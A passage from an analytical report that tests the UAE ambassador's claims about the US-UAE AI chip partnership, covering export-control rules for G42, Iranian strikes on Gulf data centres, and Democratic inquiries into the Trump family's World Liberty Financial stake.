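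Warren's smuggling argument is stronger for small electronic parts passing through Dubai's ports than for racks of chips in a guarded building, where the bigger risks are remote access and G42's conduct. G42's break with Huawei is well documented, and the US government welcomed it, so the case against the company rests mostly on its past and on doubts about whether the break is complete.

### Is the UAE "not hedging"?

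Otaiba's claim seems to be true for advanced AI chips. Even when G42 struggled to get Nvidia's chips, it turned to AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, which are all American.

In its wider foreign relations, the UAE has kept its trade and military ties with China, and in 2024 it joined the BRICS group, of which China is a leading member. Helberg, defending the UAE before Congress, said it has "worked to address" Washington's concerns about Emirati transactions involving China. He added that the United States has such concerns about most of its partners, including Canada. His defence is fair, but it implies that some transactions still worry Washington.

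It is also unclear how long the commitment would last if China caught up. Xiao said G42 was choosing the leaders in AI, and the American lead makes that choice easy. If Chinese chips became as good and came with fewer conditions, the UAE would have a much stronger reason to hedge.

### From a framework to the first deliveries

During Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments agreed on a pathway for the UAE to buy advanced chips. The terms under discussion would have let the UAE import up to 500,000 high-end Nvidia chips a year through 2027, with about a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there, according to Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report.

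Middle East Eye, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the sales then stalled because some American officials did not want to sell directly to a company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon. The October deal, worth billions of dollars, left out G42 and covered only American companies such as Oracle.

In November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, on condition that both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). A GB300 does roughly two and a half times as much computing as an H100, so G42's limit equals about 88,000 H100s, or about a third of the computing power Epoch AI expects the campus's first 200 megawatts to provide.

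Otaiba announced the first deliveries in May 2026 but gave no number, so it is hard to tell how much of the approved amount the UAE had received. He probably meant the first deliveries under the new partnership, since G42 had already obtained licences for Nvidia chips under the Biden administration.

### The July 2026 rule

When the Commerce Department moved the UAE to Country Group A:5 in July 2026, it also took the country off two restrictive lists, D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical, biological and missile technology (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026).

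Exports to countries in Group A:5 can qualify for an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. It lets American companies export certain military items, satellites and industrial equipment without applying for a licence each time, although they must still meet conditions and keep records. In most A:5 countries the exception covers buyers in general, but in the UAE it covers only recipients on an approved list.

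The department had been enforcing its licence requirement for the most advanced AI chips only for countries in certain D groups, including D:4, so taking the UAE off D:4 would have ended the requirement there. It therefore kept a special requirement for the UAE, under which a supplier still needs a licence unless the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the approved list.

| Recipient | AI chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | Limits |
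|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | Yes | Includes their subsidiaries |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department acts |
| MGX | No | No | The department intends to review its licence applications favourably |
| Other companies | No | No | May apply to join the list |

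When a company applies to join the list, the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide and must consult the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not require him to consult the Pentagon, where some officials had doubts about G42. In a letter, Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office asked whether the Departments of State, Energy and Defense had approved the UAE's new status.

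The change may also weaken the safeguards Otaiba describes. In November 2025, G42 had to accept security and reporting conditions to get its licence. Now that G42 can receive chips without a licence, the department has lost its most direct way of attaching conditions to each new sale. The July rule does not mention the Regulated Technology Environment or require audits of approved buyers. The conditions may survive in the 2025 framework or in agreements with individual companies, but the public rule does not guarantee them. Conditions on earlier licences presumably still apply to chips already delivered.

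### Remote access and the April 2027 deadline

The approvals do not override Part 744 of the export rules, which covers who uses an item and for what. The law firm Covington explains that a company headquartered in China still needs a licence to receive the chips, even in the UAE. In July, the restrictions on renting chips were narrower and applied mainly when a supplier knew that the chips would train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction.

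In November 2026 the department extended Part 744 to ordinary commercial renting. Suppliers now need a licence to supply chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance, or about 760 H100s, which is only 0.3% of the computing power expected from the campus's first 200 megawatts. The rule also counts linked data centres together and covers chips whose use changes after export.

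Because the new control is in Part 744, it should apply to approved recipients in the UAE too. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres and exporters must also check whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The control gives American officials a public, binding rule against the kind of remote use that worries them most. Enforcing it still depends on identifying the customers, so G42's monitoring system could be more useful now than when the company proposed it.

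If G42 and Core42 have not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply to stay on the list. The rule does not define the phrase, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). G42 has reportedly held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

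The effect on security would depend on the terms. If American owners appointed the managers and controlled access to the chips, G42 would be closer to the GlobalFoundries model. Changing only the company's legal registration, while Sheikh Tahnoon stayed in charge, would change very little inside the data centres.

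## Does the AI partnership rest on the security alliance, as he says?

The AI partnership rests only partly on the security alliance. The US government cited the military alliance when it improved the UAE's export status in July 2026, but it tied licence-free AI chips to a separate agreement on AI and investment. Many Democrats in Congress suspect that a large Emirati investment in the Trump family's crypto company also played a part.

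### From weapons to chips

Al Otaiba argues that the United States can trust the UAE with other sensitive technology because it has armed the country for decades. In his statement of 10 July 2026, he wrote that Washington had "entrusted" the UAE with civilian nuclear technology and America's most advanced defence systems. He said the Major Defense Partner designation reflected "the depth of trust across the bilateral relationship", and he presented the new export status as the next step. He did not explicitly apply the argument to AI chips, which the same decision covered.

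The Major Defense Partner designation commits the two countries to less than its name suggests. When President Biden gave it to the UAE in September 2024, the two governments spoke of joint training, exercises and closer work between American, Emirati and Indian forces. It is not a treaty, and it does not oblige the United States to defend the UAE or the UAE to join American wars. Nor does it promise AI chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 close partners buy advanced chips freely, but it left out the UAE and India, the only two Major Defense Partners. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

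India's experience somewhat supports Otaiba's claim. India became a Major Defense Partner in 2016, and the United States moved it to Country Group A:5 two years later. But by then India had joined three of the four international groups that coordinate export controls, and the UAE has joined none.

The bigger problem with Otaiba's inference is that the weapons and the chips involve different rivals. The UAE fears Iran, so it has good reason to guard American air defences and use them well. American worries about chips mostly concern China, which the UAE treats as a major trading partner. Decades of care with weapons show that the Emirati government can follow strict rules when its own safety depends on them, but they are weaker evidence of how it would behave when the rules cost it business with a country it does not fear.

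### What the Iran war changed

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which then attacked Gulf states that host American bases. Otaiba could now cite attacks on an American ally, as well as past arms sales, to support his argument.

In his letter of 17 March, Al Otaiba wrote that Iran had launched nearly 2,000 missiles and drones at the UAE and that UAE forces had intercepted more than 93% of them. Eight days later, in his Wall Street Journal op-ed *The UAE Stands Up to Iran* (2026), he wrote that Iran had launched more than 2,180 and that more than 95% had been intercepted. By 31 March the number launched at the UAE had passed 2,400, nearly 40% of everything Iran had launched, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Briefs Business Community on U.A.E. Resilience* (2026).

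Even at the interception rate in the op-ed, as many as 100 missiles and drones could have got through by late March. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026), Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, reports similar rates for the whole Gulf up to 6 May. Defences stopped about 93% of ballistic missiles and 95% of drones, which left about 400 impacts. Both sets of figures probably rely on official counts. According to the German broadcaster DW, the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence suggesting that Emirati authorities repeatedly downplayed or distorted the effects of drone strikes. The defences very likely stopped most of the attacks, but the percentages are less certain.

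The op-ed also shows the limits of the alliance. Al Otaiba wrote that Emirati officials had told Iran before the war that nobody would use UAE territory or airspace to strike it. The UAE was therefore trying to stay out of an American campaign, as the designation allowed. Yet the Commerce Department later praised the UAE for supporting that campaign, without saying how. Both accounts could be true if the UAE helped with intelligence, supplies or air defence, or changed its policy once Iran attacked.

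### Data centres within Iran's range

In early March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another landed near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region lost service. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict.

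On 15 September, Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones or only in Bahrain (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still working to restore the other two UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, but Kahn notes that outsiders don't know whether the strikes affected any of the military's work.

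In April the Guard threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, if the United States attacked Iran's power plants (The Next Web, *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). It had also named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets", including Nvidia, Oracle and G42 (w.media, *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*, 2026). There are no public reports of a hit on the campus, but the threat means that a decision in Washington, which the UAE may not control, could make it a target.

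A high interception rate also protects a data centre less well than it protects a city. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, pointed out that an attacker can take a data centre offline by destroying some of its cooling equipment. Suppose Iran sends 20 drones at the campus and defences have a 95% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is then about 64%. A single hit could put part of the site out of use for months, though it would not destroy a gigawatt of computing.

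At the AI+ Expo in May, Al Otaiba said the UAE was reviewing its data centres and would "harden what needs hardening and close the gaps that were exposed". A supplier of blast-proof panels cited in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, said walls and protection for servers could add 5% to 7% to the cost of a data centre. For one gigawatt of the campus, that would be $1.5 billion to $2.7 billion. The protection would help against debris and small drones, but much less against a direct hit from a ballistic missile.

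Soliman recommends spreading computing over several sites, with backup power and cooling, and considers giving data centres their own air defences. The UAE's reported plan to split up the campus fits this advice. The country is also considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Spreading out the chips would limit the damage from any one strike, but air defences would have more places to protect.

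### Did the companies stay?

In his March letter, Al Otaiba said that Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and other partners "have not flinched". Two weeks later he told business leaders that no major American company had reconsidered its commitment and that AI cooperation was "business as usual", according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's summary.

None of the main American partners in the campus appears to have withdrawn publicly. Khazna, the campus's developer, told Fattah and colleagues that it had seen no slowdown in demand, and OpenAI said it was making good progress in the UAE. Amazon says it is replacing its damaged infrastructure.

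"Business as usual" was still an exaggeration. Two weeks before the letter, Amazon had advised customers to move their work out of the region. Nearly three months into the war, The Next Web reported that Pure Data Centre Group, a developer, had temporarily paused investment decisions in the Middle East and that other companies were taking longer over theirs. An adviser to data-centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that some international investors were carrying on almost as before and others were waiting. That article appeared in September, just after fighting between Iran and the United States had resumed.

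The UAE can also pursue its AI plans abroad. MGX raised $49 billion for an AI fund in July. G42 already has four times as much computing capacity in the United States as at home, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*. Building abroad would protect Emirati investments and perhaps create the American jobs Otaiba promises, but it would weaken his case for serving half the world from Abu Dhabi.

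### Did the war prove the alliance?

Soliman thinks Iran's attacks failed in their main purpose, which was to frighten investors. He argues that the Gulf still has money, cheap energy and a good location, and that its defences performed credibly. He also points out that Taiwan built the world's leading chip industry under threat of invasion. The comparison is useful but limited, because Taiwan's factories were hard to replace, while many AI customers can rent computing power elsewhere.

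Joseph Farsakh makes the opposing case in CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, asking whether alignment with Washington caused the threat. The UAE had aligned itself most closely, by establishing relations with Israel and working closely with its security services, and Iran attacked it harder than more cautious neighbours. Farsakh expects Gulf governments to seek more independence, but doubts they will move their technology investments elsewhere.

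Otaiba says Iran attacked the UAE because the country is only 40 miles away and has an open society, which he calls "the argument Iran can't win". Distance surely mattered, but Iran cited American military links as its reason for targeting data centres, and it attacked the UAE despite the promise about its airspace. The alliance therefore probably increased the danger to the UAE, though it also supplied many of the weapons that helped defend the country.

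The war is good evidence that the UAE will stand by the United States under fire, but it is a poor argument for putting more compute in Abu Dhabi. Companies can still use the site for work that they can quickly move elsewhere, but it would be risky to keep anything there that the American government or military could not do without.

### The official reasons for the July 2026 rule

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Commerce Department said the upgrade recognised the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. It also cited the UAE's "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology". Freifeld likewise linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran.

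These reasons fit the military side of the upgrade, which also removed restrictions on American support for Emirati drone programmes. The department said it wanted the Emirati military better equipped to support American interests in the region.

The department explained the AI chips separately. It said that licence-free access was consistent with the AI framework of May 2025, and that the UAE had reaffirmed its investment commitments under that framework, including matching investments in American AI infrastructure. In the official account, the chips are therefore part of a deal on AI and investment that the two governments made nine months before the war.

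The two explanations may have overlapped. Senator Elizabeth Warren's August letter cites a Wall Street Journal headline saying the UAE was "rewarded" with chips for supporting the war. The war may well have made officials more willing to grant something they were already considering, but it cannot explain why they approved chips for G42 in November 2025.

### The World Liberty Financial stake

President Trump, his sons and the sons of his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, founded World Liberty Financial, a crypto company. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that associates of Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42 and MGX, had secretly agreed to buy 49% of the crypto company for $500 million. They signed the deal four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to a letter from five senior Senate Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026).

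House Oversight Democrats (2026) wrote that about $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities and $31 million to entities linked to Witkoff. G42's chief executive and general counsel got two of the five seats on World Liberty's board.

MGX then invested $2 billion in Binance, a crypto exchange, and paid with World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to keep worth one dollar. The issuer holds the dollars that customers pay for the tokens and usually keeps the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in use.

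The stake came in January 2025, and MGX's use of the stablecoin became public in early May, about two weeks before the two governments announced their AI partnership. Washington approved chips for G42 that November and eased the rules in July 2026. Democrats allege that the payments influenced the approvals. Warren (2026) called the July decision a "corrupt deal" the day it was made, and said Trump had made $263 million in connection with the stake (*Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*). In House Oversight Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026), committee staff also allege that Trump's wider business dealings defy the Constitution's ban on payments from foreign governments.

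The timing and the overlap between the people involved are good reasons to investigate. The same sheikh backed the investment and led the company that wanted the chips, and he reportedly lobbied American officials for them afterwards. The administration also overruled career staff who warned about China. But these facts do not show that anyone agreed to exchange money for chips. In their letters to inspectors and committee chairs, the Democrats ask whether the investment influenced policy.

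Some evidence also points the other way. House Oversight Democrats wrote that Trump approved 500,000 chips for the UAE in May 2025, but that was only the annual number under discussion, and G42 waited another six months for a much smaller approval. The Saudi company Humain got the same allowance as G42 without any known stake in World Liberty, although the Trump family has other business in Saudi Arabia. This suggests the administration wanted to sell chips to the Gulf anyway. The July rule applied only to the UAE, so no such comparison is possible for it.

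### Inquiries and replies

In February 2026, 15 House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate whether outside financial interests had influenced the licences. In June the five senators asked the Republican chairs of their committees to hold hearings.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, said he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the Trump family. He did not answer when asked whether Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had, according to *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests* (2026), from Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office. Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Lutnick the same question in August.

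The White House has said that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that he has no conflicts of interest. World Liberty has denied that the investment had anything to do with chips. IBTimes UK's *Trump Asked if Foreign Investors Are Buying Influence* (2026) reports that when *60 Minutes* asked Trump in November whether foreign investors were buying influence through the company, he said he did not know. The Emirati government appears to have given no detailed public answer. Otaiba does not mention World Liberty in his March letter, his May speech or his July statement. This is unsurprising, but it means he does not address the explanation that most threatens his own. He says the UAE has been a loyal ally through six administrations, but a partnership tied to one president's family business might not last into the next administration.

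Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Until then, the members asking for hearings are in the minority and cannot issue subpoenas on their own. Gulf governments are preparing for investigations, according to PressTV's *Trump's key Arab allies brace for corruption scrutiny* (2026). PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster and was relaying another report. In December, four House Democrats asked two financial regulators to investigate World Liberty, delay its bank charter application and respond by the 18th, according to CoinLab's *House Democrats urge OCC to hold World Liberty's bank charter* (2026).

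The Commerce Department's records would be the most useful evidence on the chip decisions. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks have asked for the documents behind the July rule. They have also asked whether the White House requested the change and what the UAE had done to convince the department that it no longer posed a risk of diversion.
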